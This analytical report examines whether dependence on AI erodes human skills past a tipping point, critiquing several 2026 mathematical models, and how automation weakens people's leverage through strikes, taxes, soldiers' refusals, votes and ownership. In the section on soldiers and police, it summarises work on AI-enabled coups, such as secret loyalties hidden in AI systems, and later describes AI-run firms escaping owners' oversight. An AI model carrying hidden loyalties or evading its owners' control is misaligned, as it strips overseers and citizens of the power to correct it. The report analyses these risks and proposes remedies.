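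Suppose a profession has 7,000 members, evenly spread over careers of 35 years, and takes eight years to train a newcomer. If it stops training, 200 members retire each year. After ten years, 5,000 are left. After 27 years, 1,600 are left, and a newcomer who starts any later can't complete the full eight years under someone who trained in the old way. In general, the time available to restart training is the length of a career minus the length of the training. The real deadline would be earlier, because the remaining 1,600 were the most junior members when training stopped and may have worked with AI for most of the time since.

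Older workers can also lose a skill while still in their jobs. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the study, worries more about newcomers. He expects that future programmers, accountants and lawyers may not understand the foundations of their work if AI takes over the basic tasks on which beginners used to learn. A trial that the AI company Anthropic ran with 52 software engineers gives some early support for this concern. Engineers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the task they had just done, compared with 67% for those without one. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in the code.

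This makes the hiring of beginners more informative than total employment. Some firms that told surveys in early 2026 that AI had not changed the size of their workforce could have been keeping experienced staff and taking on fewer trainees. But entry-level hiring can also fall because sales are weak, borrowing is expensive, or employers hired too many beginners a few years earlier. If it fell mainly in jobs where AI can do beginners' work, and held up elsewhere in the same firms, AI would be the more likely cause.

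When a profession doesn't hire a year's trainees, it loses those future skilled workers whether the cause is a recession or AI. The cause does affect how long hiring stays low. Hiring usually picks up after a recession, leaving the profession with a gap of a few years. If AI has made beginners unprofitable, hiring may stay low until nobody is left who can teach them.

AI might make lost skills easier to relearn. When the agency needed to relearn how to make Fogbank, no machine was still making it, whereas an AI system that had replaced a profession would still be doing the work and could explain it to students at any hour. Students would also have plenty of recorded cases to study. The school experiments are a reason for some caution, because even the hint-giving tutor more than doubled performance during practice without making students better at working alone. Students who want to check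 or replace an AI system would also be learning from that system what counts as a mistake.

### Which skills people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without losing power. Few adults can do long division quickly in their heads, and this hasn't made governments less able to set taxes. The worry dates back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Margondai and colleagues discuss this objection at length and accept that writing, printing and calculators did not cause the collapse that people feared.

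They give three reasons to think AI is different. A calculator replaces one narrow function, while AI can replace the user's judgement. Companies often design AI products to keep people using them, which no calculator maker did. And many AI systems adapt to their users, so the system learns about the person while the person practises less. The first reason seems the most important here. The other two help explain why people might come to depend on AI quickly, but they don't show that this dependence would make people lose any power.

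Someone who cannot do long division can still notice an implausible total, try a second calculator or ask one of the many people who remember the method. No such check is available to someone who cannot judge a medical diagnosis, and a second AI system may make the same mistakes as the first. To take a function back from AI, people need at least to recognise bad work, find its cause, teach others to do both, and keep the work going while they rebuild their other skills.

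Finding the cause of a fault seems to be one of the more easily lost skills. The pilots could still fly the aircraft and nearly always noticed that an instrument was wrong, but many could not work out what to do about it. The software engineers with AI assistants did worst on questions about errors. Both studies were small and neither followed people over time, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, an office that has delegated its work to AI could be left with staff who notice that something is wrong but cannot find the cause.

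## Mathematical models of a tipping point in dependence on AI

There is little experimental evidence on how lost skills return. Mathematical models are another way to study the question, and researchers published several in 2026. Some have a tipping point, a level of AI use or AI ability past which human skill collapses and stays low even if people later use AI less. A reliable model of this kind could help locate the point of no return, so it matters whether the tipping points come from evidence or from the modellers' choice of equations.

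### Two stable states

A system is bistable if it can settle in either of two stable states, depending on where it starts. A canoe, for example, is stable both upright and upside down. It rights itself after a small wave, but a big wave turns it over. It then stays upside down, even after the lake is calm again, until someone gets in the water and turns it back. This is hysteresis, in which a system does not return to its old state just because the cause of the change has gone back to its former level.

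Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, built a model in which human skill behaves like this. It follows a group's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, z, on a scale from 0 to 1:

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The left side is the rate at which z changes. On the right, s is the amount of diagnosing, experimenting and correcting that people still do themselves, and it falls as they use more AI. The first term represents the ability people rebuild through this activity, and the second represents the ability they lose through routine. The numbers η and ρ set the speed of each.

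The exponent γ determines whether there is a tipping point. Battu assumes that it is greater than 1, on the grounds that a group without mentors, routines or institutional memory gets less out of each hour of practice. With γ = 2, the value in Battu's example, halving an already low ability cuts the rate of rebuilding to about a quarter but the rate of loss only to a half. Below some level, loss therefore wins. Battu's formulas and example values give these results:

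| AI use (0 to 1) | Ability that a capable group keeps | Level below which ability collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.583 | 50% | 50% |
| above 0.583 | none | any level |

Suppose AI use stays at its maximum until the group's ability has fallen to 3%. If people then give up AI entirely, their ability keeps falling, because they need more than 5% to recover on their own. A training programme would first have to raise their ability above 5%.

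If γ is 1 or less, the tipping point disappears and ability recovers smoothly once people use less AI. Battu did not estimate γ from data and presents the numbers as illustrations. The model also assumes that AI replaces people's own exploration. An AI system that encourages people to explore more raises their ability in the long run.

### A model of skill and delegation

In Battu's model, the level of AI use is set outside the model. Park, Kim and Han's *The enrichment paradox* adds people's decisions about how much to delegate. Their model has one equation for human capability, H, and one for the share of tasks that people delegate, D. H, D and the AI's capability, K, all range from 0 to 1. The Greek letters in their equations have different meanings from those in Battu's.

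dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The four terms work as follows:

- α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) is learning, at a speed set by α. People learn only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D, and they learn more slowly as they approach mastery. They learn faster if they already know something, and the small number ε lets them make a start from nothing.
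- βHD is forgetting. It is faster the more people delegate and the more skill they have left to lose.
- γ(K − H)(1 − D)D is a response to performance. People delegate more when AI is better than they are, and less when it is worse.
- δD(1 − D)D̄ is social pressure. People delegate more if others do, where D̄ is the average level of delegation. If everyone is alike, D̄ equals D.

When K is below 1, a society can settle into either full capability with no delegation (H = 1, D = 0) or no capability with complete delegation (H = 0, D = 1). Which state it reaches depends on which side of a dividing line it starts. When K reaches 1, full capability stops being stable, and any society that delegates at all drifts into complete dependence.

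### The simulated threshold

The equations therefore have a tipping point at K = 1. The paper's main result, a threshold near 0.85, comes instead from a simulation of 100 individuals over 200 time steps, which Park and colleagues ran 50 times at each of 50 values of K. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95.

Park and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to chance, because random fluctuations in the simulation can push individuals across the dividing line. The starting point seems to matter at least as much. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. With that start, the equations lead to complete dependence at K = 0.85 even without randomness (this report's calculation, using the paper's baseline values). But in the paper's supplement, a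 society that starts with a capability of 0.95 and delegates 2% of its tasks keeps nearly all its capability at every K below 1. The threshold also depends on the share of tasks AI can do at all. The simulation sets this share at 70%, but neither equation includes it.

To compare K with real AI systems, Park and colleagues divided the systems' scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025. The paper treats these values as upper bounds. Taken literally, they would mean that society passed the threshold in 2023, but no hospital could have replaced its doctors with GPT-4, even though it had the maximum score of 1.00 in medicine, based on the US licensing exam.

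Park and colleagues write that the evidence supports the model's rates of forgetting but not its bistability or its threshold, and they call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

### How long recovery takes in the model

The paper is less careful about irreversibility. Its equations do not support its claim that recovery from complete dependence is possible in theory but far too slow to matter, with a timescale of 1/(αε), or 2,000 time units. The calculations in this subsection are this report's own and use the baseline values in the paper's supplement: α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01.

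If people stop using AI altogether, D is 0, the forgetting term vanishes and the capability equation has an exact solution. The time that capability takes to rise from H₀ to H₁ is

t = 1/(α(1 + ε)) × ln[(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) / ((H₀ + ε)(1 − H₁))]

For a rise from 0.01 to 0.5, this gives about 78 time units, which matches the 77.8 in the paper's sensitivity analysis. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 units for the rise from 0 to 0.5, but the exact answer is about 92. The larger figure seems to come from assuming that recovery stays at its initial pace. At H = 0, capability grows by only 0.0005 per time unit, and full recovery at that pace would take 2,000 units, but people learn faster as they regain skill.

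In this model, capability recovers faster than it declines. Under complete delegation it takes about 130 time units to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, and 78 to climb back. The paper's claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo therefore does not follow from the equations. If a society starts with full capability, delegates everything for ten years and then gives up AI, its capability is at least 0.5 within six years, whether a time unit is a week, a month or a year.

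All of this assumes that delegation drops to zero and stays there. With γ and δ both at 0.5, the delegation equation simplifies to

dD/dt = 0.5D(1 − D)(K − H + D)

so delegation rises whenever K + D is greater than H. If the government bans AI and lifts the ban when capability reaches 0.5, an AI system with K = 0.85 is still much better than the people, and they start delegating again. The ban would have to last until capability had passed 0.85, which takes about 112 units from a start of 0.01. Without a ban, people never stop. What traps a society in this model is mainly that delegation does not fall. Skill can regrow once people practise.

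The trap is also stronger than it should be, because the dependent state remains stable even at K = 0, when the AI can do nothing. In a society that delegates 95% of its tasks and has 5% of its capability left, D is larger than H, so delegation rises towards 100% even though every delegated task fails. This is an artefact of the social-pressure term, which can only push people to delegate more. In reality, people whose neighbours had gone back to doing their own work would presumably feel some pressure to do the same.

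None of this shows that real skills would return quickly. Teachers may retire, training colleges may close, and practice alone may not be enough to restore a skill. These are reasons to expect irreversibility, but the model does not include them.

### The fit to school test scores

Park and colleagues tested their model on 102 mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They took each country's internet use as a proxy for delegation. With three fitted parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores. Separate straight lines for each country account for 98.1% but need 30 parameters, and their model does better on a standard statistic that penalises extra parameters.

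The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Because internet use replaces D, the PISA test covers only the capability equation, which on its own has one stable level of capability for any fixed level of delegation. The second stable state comes from the delegation equation, which is not tested. Much of the variation is also between countries that scored high throughout and countries that scored low throughout. The model apparently needs a starting score for each country to reproduce these differences, but the paper does not count the starting scores among its three parameters. The last of these tests also took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the data do not reflect the technology that the model is about.

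Newer results are mixed. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, average mathematics scores across OECD members fell by 22 points between 2015 and 2025, which is the direction the model predicts. But Bianet's *Turkey posts significant gains in PISA 2025 while socioeconomic gaps persist* reports that Turkey, one of the 15 countries, gained nine points between 2022 and 2025, reaching 462. By this report's calculation from the paper's fitted values, scores in a country at Turkey's 2022 level should fall once more than about 58% of people use the internet, and internet use in Turkey is well above that. Schools can improve for many reasons, so one good result does not refute the model, but it does suggest that internet use is a poor measure of delegation.

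### Simulated practice and AI failures

Park and colleagues also simulated rules that require people to do some of their work without AI. At K = 0.9, capability ends up at 0.159 without such a rule. It rises to 0.218 if people do 10% of tasks unaided, 0.305 at 20%, 0.418 at 30% and 0.528 at 40%. The paper describes the 20% rule, about one day a week, as preserving 92% more capability than having no rule, but a society under the 20% rule still loses more than two-thirds of its capability. Of these rules, only the 40% rule brings capability above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience.

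Random AI failures have a similar effect, because they too force people to practise. In simulations at K = 0.9, capability is 0.127 if the AI never fails and 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable. However, their model leaves out the harm an outage can cause, such as deaths in a hospital whose staff, at an eighth of their former capability, have to manage for a day without the software. Planned practice gives people the same experience at a time they choose.

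How much practice helps depends on assumptions that the equations don't include. Under the published capability equation, people who delegate a constant 80% of their tasks keep less than 1% of their capability (this report's calculation), far below the simulation's 0.305 under the 20% rule. Most of the difference probably comes from the simulation's assumption that AI can do only 70% of tasks, which gives people extra practice on the rest. The finding that practice preserves skill is plausible, but it would be unwise to base a legal minimum for practice on these figures.

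### A model in which capacity can only fall

Sahoo puts a date on the threshold. The model follows an institution's capacity to contest and change what AI systems recommend, C, from one year to the next:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α if capacity goes unused)

In Sahoo's model, D is again the share of decisions that the institution delegates. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly erosion from delegation, at 0.08 and α, the yearly loss from disuse, at 0.09. At these rates, the institution passes an "irreversibility threshold" after 15 to 20 years. Passing it takes 40 to 50 years at slower rates and 8 to 12 at faster ones.

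The equation has no term that increases capacity, so it rules out recovery by assumption. If a ministry switched off its AI systems, hired a thousand analysts and made every decision by hand, D would be 0 and the staff would be using their capacity. The equation would then become C(t+1) = C(t), and capacity would stay the same. Sahoo reports that thoroughly redesigning institutions would put capacity on a path to recovery, but this equation cannot produce that result.

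For the same reason, the equation does not support Sahoo's claim of bistability, which would require a high level of capacity to which the institution returns after a disturbance. In the equation, capacity can stay constant at any level if the institution delegates nothing and stays in practice, and otherwise it shrinks.

Sahoo chose the threshold; the model has no sudden drop at that point. Under full delegation and disuse, capacity falls smoothly by 17% a year. It is below 50% of its starting level after four years, below 25% after eight and below 10% after thirteen. After 15 years 6% remains, and after 20 years about 2%. These figures and those in the next paragraph are this report's calculations. If an institution were considered beyond recovery at half its original capacity, it would cross the threshold in year 4, whereas a 5% threshold would put the crossing in year 17.

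Sahoo does not state the capacity level of the threshold, and the published dates imply different levels. Under full delegation and disuse, 8% to 13% of capacity remains after 40 to 50 years at the slower rates, but only 2% to 6% remains after 15 to 20 years at the middle rates. Anything that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year will eventually fall below any level above zero, though Sahoo takes the existence of a threshold at all three sets of rates as a sign of robustness.

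The evidence for the rates is also poor. For the loss from disuse, Sahoo cites Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown (2009) as showing that complex cognitive skills decline by 10% to 20% a month without practice. *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, the paper cited, argues that the passage of time is not the main reason people forget things from short-term memory. For the erosion from delegation, Sahoo's sources on how organisations lose capability when people change roles include "Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity". Sahoo also turns an experimental loss of 10% to 15% a month into a yearly rate of 0.10 to 0.15, but a monthly loss of that size compounds to 72% to 86% a year.

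Sahoo's historical test uses the US federal budget. Sahoo says that spending on prevention, such as research and preparedness, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86% of all federal spending to about 52%. These percentages don't fit the budget, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007 and $150 billion is 86% of only about $174 billion. They may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the dollar figures are right, they describe how priorities shifted after a financial crisis, and no AI system was making the decisions.

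### Which assumptions produce a threshold

A threshold exists only if some process speeds up the loss of skill, or slows its recovery, as skill falls. In Battu's model, people become worse at rebuilding skill as they lose it. In *The enrichment paradox*, they become more inclined to delegate. If delegation in the second model is instead fixed at 20%, capability settles at about 85% from any starting point, and if it is fixed at 50%, capability settles at about 41% (this report's calculations). Skill still declines, but it has no second state to get stuck in.

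Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, proved the same for a similar model. If a learner delegates a fixed share of the work, their skill has one stable level. If they delegate more whenever AI has been doing better, which is a sensible habit, there are two stable outcomes. In the standard example, where AI has a skill of 0.5, two learners who also start at 0.5 can end up at opposite extremes because one initially delegates slightly less than a third of the work and the other slightly more. Better AI enlarges the range of starting points that end in dependence. The model avoids the odd result at K = 0, because that range vanishes as the AI's skill approaches zero.

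Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, found a different tipping point in an economic model of the knowledge that a whole society shares, such as the principles of medicine. People add a little to this stock of knowledge when they work on their own problems. If AI gives sufficiently accurate advice and people respond by making much less effort, the stock can shrink until it disappears. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the result depends on how sharply people cut their effort as AI improves, which has not been estimated. If professional standards or curiosity keep people working at problems, collapse is unlikely.

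The evidence so far is inconclusive. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study which found that questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Programmers may have stopped working through problems, or they may now work through them in private chats that researchers cannot see. They may also be spending the time they save on harder problems, which could add to shared knowledge. In one version of Park and colleagues' model, people spend the saved time on a second skill, which helps only while AI is good at one skill and poor at the other.

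The different mechanisms call for different remedies. If people are trapped because they keep delegating, someone with enough authority could free them by restricting AI for long enough, and the main question is whether anyone has that authority. If their skills have fallen too low to rebuild on their own, a restriction would fail without teachers and training. In the economists' model, according to a summary from MIT, the remedy is a temporary moratorium on AI agents to bring shared knowledge back above the tipping point, followed by a permanent limit on how accurate the agents' advice may be.

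Models like these help researchers work out which assumptions lead to a threshold, and so what to measure. They can't yet predict when a society would reach one. *The enrichment paradox* does not specify how much real time a step of its simulation represents, Battu's numbers are illustrative, and Sahoo's dates depend on an arbitrary cutoff. Nobody knows how much capability societies have now on any of these scales, or whether they are on the safe side of a dividing line, if there is one.

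Battu proposes an experiment that could show whether hysteresis exists. Researchers would bring randomly chosen teams to the same final level of AI use by different routes. Some teams, for example, might use AI heavily for months and then cut back. Researchers would then give every team unfamiliar problems, and give some teams extra training. If the teams' results depended only on their final level of AI use, there would be no sign of hysteresis. If the former heavy users did worse, and training closed the gap, the idea of a tipping point would have its first direct support. Even then, researchers would have to follow the untrained teams long enough to distinguish a slow recovery from no recovery.

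## Bargaining power from work, taxes and military service

A government could free its people from growing dependence on AI by restricting AI for long enough, but someone would have to get the government to act. If AI can replace people's work, taxes and obedience, people who want their old influence back will not be able to regain it by withholding these things. Rulers and firms may still make concessions, but only if they want to.

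Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, give examples of concessions that states made because they needed their citizens. States invested in schools to get an educated workforce and extended political rights to get a motivated army. People could refuse to cooperate, and their refusal would have harmed the ruler more than the concession did. AI reduces that harm by automating what people would otherwise provide. How much automation a ruler needs to outlast a refusal depends on whether people are withholding work, taxes or military service.

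### Strikes and wages

Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and strikes are one way for workers to defend that share. A simple calculation shows how much automation it would take to make a strike fail. Let *a* be the share of a service's work that machines do, and *l* the share of human staff who stay at work during a strike. The service then runs at

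a + l(1 − a)

of its normal level. If the employer can hold out as long as the service stays above some minimum, *m*, the strike fails once

a ≥ (m − l)/(1 − l)

The same reasoning applies to police officers who refuse orders. With invented figures, it gives these results:

| Service | Minimum level needed | Staff who stay loyal | Automation at which refusal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports | 60% | 20% | 50% |
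| Electricity grid | 90% | 20% | 88% |
| Police holding a capital city | 30% | 10% | 22% |

As machines do more of the work, strikes cause steadily less disruption, but strikers' bargaining power can drop much faster. If machines do 40% of the work in the ports, a strike cuts service to 52%, ships queue outside the harbour and the employer has to settle. If machines do 50%, service stays at 60% during a strike and the employer can wait, even though people still do half the work. In practice the drop would be less abrupt, since most employers can survive for a few weeks with service below the minimum they need.

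A loyal minority can defeat a strike even without AI. When most US air traffic controllers walked out in August 1981, the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept a reduced service running with supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers. Machines that did part of the work would have made the strike easier to defeat.

The formula assumes that machines and loyal staff can cover for anyone who leaves. But if a port cannot run without forty technicians, they can still close it when machines do 99% of the work. Their leverage may even have grown, because the whole port now depends on them. They could probably win a good deal for themselves, but they'd have little reason to risk it for the 4,000 dockers who used to work there. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in automation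 and then collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers' bargaining power is safe.

### Tax revenue

Governments also need people's money. In the 2025 fiscal year the US federal government got about 51% of its revenue from individual income tax, 33% from payroll taxes and about 9% from corporate income tax. Part of the individual income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, but if two-thirds of it falls on pay, taxes on work supply about two-thirds of federal revenue. Nearly all of the revenue depends at least indirectly on human labour, because companies couldn't earn taxable profits without staff. Full automation would remove this dependence too.

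A government could survive a general refusal to pay taxes once its other revenue covered the spending it cannot do without, such as interest on its debt, the security forces and payments to its main supporters. This spending might be well under half of today's budget, so a refusal could stop being a serious threat to the government while people were still paying most of the taxes.

But tax leverage would probably fade more gradually than the power to strike. A government that loses half its revenue can still spend the other half, whereas a port that loses half its staff may have to close. Organised refusals to pay are also rare. Taxpayers get most of their influence from the government's interest in their prosperity, which should shrink roughly in line with their share of revenue. A finance minister who gets 60% of the budget from taxes on wages has a strong reason to care whether people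 are healthy and well trained, and a weaker one if the share is 10%.

### What happened in oil states

Oil is a partial test, because it gives governments money that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country that lives largely on such income a rentier state. Some writers warn of an "intelligence curse", in which states and companies that earn their money from AI lose the incentive to invest in people, as some oil states have.

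Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how the score depended on fuel exports, as a share of GDP, five years earlier. The estimate allowed for income, past democracy, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An increase of one standard deviation in fuel exports, a fairly typical difference between countries, went with a score 0.49 points lower. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, which fits the theory, since farming employs many people and brings the state little direct income.

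Lower taxes seem to explain only part of oil's effect on democracy. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but when Ross took this into account, the estimated effect of oil fell by only 17%. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross looked two or three years after a change in taxes instead of one. Oil states also spent more on their armed forces, which accounted for another small part of the effect.

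Countries differ in many ways that such an analysis cannot measure. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, a method known as fixed effects. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil is no longer statistically significant under this method. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) studied changes within countries using data going back to 1800 and concluded that there is no resource curse.

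In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and models. They accept that Haber and Menaldo's conclusion may hold before the 1970s but find a pronounced curse from about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries, which only gained control of the oil profits during the 1970s. Lall reached the same result after using statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data. However, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on any of three measures of democracy. Together, these studies make a moderate effect since about 1980 more likely than not.

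The evidence on reversal is more encouraging. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries after their oil production had peaked. Ten years later, 33 had become more democratic. After fifteen years, democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. People in these countries apparently regained some influence when the state needed them again.

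But citizens of those oil states didn't have to force the government to give up its oil income, because the wells ran dry. AI systems don't run out as oil does, so citizens of a state that relies on AI would have to force the change themselves, after losing the leverage they needed to do it.

Oil states also still need people. The least democratic countries Ross studied had human soldiers, police officers, judges and clerks, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. The oil evidence is therefore a poor guide to a government that can replace its taxpayers and its soldiers at the same time, and it may understate the danger.

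Other differences make the danger look smaller. Ross's measure of taxation counts taxes on company profits along with taxes on pay, so the finding that taxed countries are more democratic is no reason to think that taxes on AI profits would affect democracy the way oil money does. Private owners of AI companies might demand a say in return for their taxes, as merchants and landowners once did, though they might not use it on anyone else's behalf. In Ross's model, finding enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year lowers the democracy score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if its income is $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if its income is $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

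Ross's results don't show whether there is a threshold. The model produces an early, smooth decline, in which the first barrels of oil do the most damage, because of the way income and oil enter the equation, as Ross explains. The same data could also be consistent with a sudden loss of accountability at, say, 40% of revenue.

### Soldiers and police

Even a government that doesn't need its citizens' work or taxes has so far needed some of them to carry weapons. Kulveit and colleagues describe two resulting limits on its power. A ruler cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies soldiers and police, because the security forces might overthrow the government or let others do so. Individual officers can also refuse orders.

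Such refusals have decided uprisings. In Manila in 1986, marines sent against a group of rebel soldiers halted their armoured vehicles when civilians blocked the road, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country within days. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. This is a correlation, and some soldiers probably defect because they see that the government is already losing. Still, it is hard to see how unarmed crowds could have beaten an army in which nobody was able to refuse orders.

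The power to refuse orders could fail at a fairly low level of automation, because a threatened government can gather its loyal units in the capital and deal with the provinces later, whereas a railway has to run everywhere. The minimum level for the police in the table is therefore only 30%.

Soldiers could stop defecting almost completely while the army is still mostly human. A soldier who refuses to shoot protesters takes a great risk, which makes most sense if enough others will refuse too. If armed drones can disperse the protesters anyway, refusing saves nobody, so fewer soldiers will refuse, and those still willing will have even less reason to expect others to join them. AI surveillance might also keep soldiers from ever facing this choice, since Kulveit and colleagues expect that a sufficiently advanced state could predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the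 government.

However, machines need not obey a ruler unconditionally. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that coups have required the cooperation of many people, and that AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that appear to serve the state. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. Among other remedies, they propose training AI systems to refuse to help with coups and having independent experts check them for hidden loyalties.

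If these remedies worked, an automated army might refuse an illegal order more reliably than frightened conscripts do. But it would follow the law as its builders understood it, and many of the soldiers who changed history disobeyed orders that were legal at the time. The people who train and maintain the machines would also have some power to refuse, although a ruler can watch, pay or threaten a few hundred engineers much more easily than a hundred thousand soldiers with families all over the country.

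### Votes

Many people would expect elections to protect them even if nobody needed their work. The experience of rich oil producers partly supports this. Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and its voters have kept control of the oil money. If AI profits first arrive in countries with strong institutions, those institutions may also survive.

Norway, though, has only tested what happens when a government gains a large income that doesn't come from taxing its people. The government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and fight, and most of them pay tax. An election also has force only if officials and soldiers act on the result. At present, a defeated president who tries to stay in office has to persuade thousands of them to go along. If governments delegate much more to AI systems, voters might keep the right to choose a government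 but lose practical influence, because AI systems could make most of that government's choices.

### Owning the machines

People could also live off their property. The argument is that if humans own the companies, they will still receive the profits and direct the economy even when AI systems do all the work.

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares this plan with the fate of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class owned most of the land and controlled politics. Industry needed enormous investment, which should have favored people who already had capital, but the aristocracy lost its dominance within one or two centuries. The best returns came from factories and railways, often under new owners who had started small and reinvested their profits. Landowners couldn't easily tell which ventures would succeed or how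 much rent a factory could pay.

Beren's central argument is that if newcomers capture 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks by 1% each time. It falls to half after 69 rounds and to a tenth after 230. Beren thinks that established owners in real economies probably capture less than half of the new value, and at that rate their share would drop below a tenth in four rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. This disempowerment would be relative, since the owners could still grow richer.

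Rothery notes that British landed families invested in mining, railways and other urban and industrial ventures, and describes their decline as gradual. According to Macmillan's *The British Aristocracy*, a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land in the mid-nineteenth century, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of that century. One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong objected that the heirs of Europe's nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this overlooks the many noble families who lost everything to war, revolution or land reform.

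The arithmetic also depends on whether the newcomers can own property. Industrialists could own factories, but AI systems can't legally own anything at present, so any value today's owners lose goes to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to hold property, openly or in effect. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that if AI systems faithfully served their owners, this would resemble an industrial revolution in which many of the industrialists and workers were devoted to enriching the aristocrats. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a related argument that if everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone's capital grows at the same rate and the shares stay roughly fixed.

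Fixed shares of capital would do little for people who own almost nothing, and the shares may not stay fixed. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell discusses Thomas Piketty's finding that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones, because rich people save more and can pay for better management. So capital ownership might keep power with a minority of humans while most people lose theirs.

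Beren's argument about control is stronger. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone with a small stake in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. If AI systems ran the companies faster and in ways no investor could follow, the owners might lose practical control long before they lost their shares. Beren suggests that the practical point of no return could come when they lose that control. An owner who can't tell whether the managers are following instructions has little more than a claim to the profits, and that claim is worth something only while a court will enforce it.

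### Living on payments from the state

Governments could still tax AI profits and share out the money. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that if AI creates enough wealth, a basic income could keep everyone materially comfortable. That seems right, but people could be comfortable and still have no influence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution could make the political problem worse. If a government stops relying on its citizens' taxes and pays them out of AI profits instead, they come to depend on it, and it can use the payments to influence them. A family that needs the monthly transfer to pay its rent may hesitate to join a protest, particularly if the officials who send the money also know who attended.

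Pensioners are a counterexample, since many of them live mainly on state payments that governments are often afraid to cut. But pensioners vote in large numbers in countries where the state still needs workers, and workers have reason to support pensions because most have parents and expect to grow old. Nobody has seen what happens to a basic income when the whole population lives on it and has no other leverage over the government.

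Results varied widely among oil states. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person in the two decades to 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman built extensive public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed very poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, even the generous oil states funded welfare to prevent revolt, and an automated police force would remove that reason to keep funding it.

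### How one loss leads to others

Citizens who have lost their economic power might not be able to use their votes to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture won't necessarily keep one another in check, because each can influence the others in ways that harm people as well as ways that help them. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

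Groups of people who might have been able to help each other can lose their leverage one after another. Imagine that the dockers in the earlier example lose their strike. Some leave the union, which then has less money for election campaigns. The port companies have more money, partly because they pay less in wages, and they spend some of it on lobbying against a tax on automation. Without that tax, other employers automate sooner. The government comes to rely on a few large companies for its revenue and is reluctant to offend them. When the former dockers march on parliament, they meet a police force that has replaced a quarter of its officers with machines.

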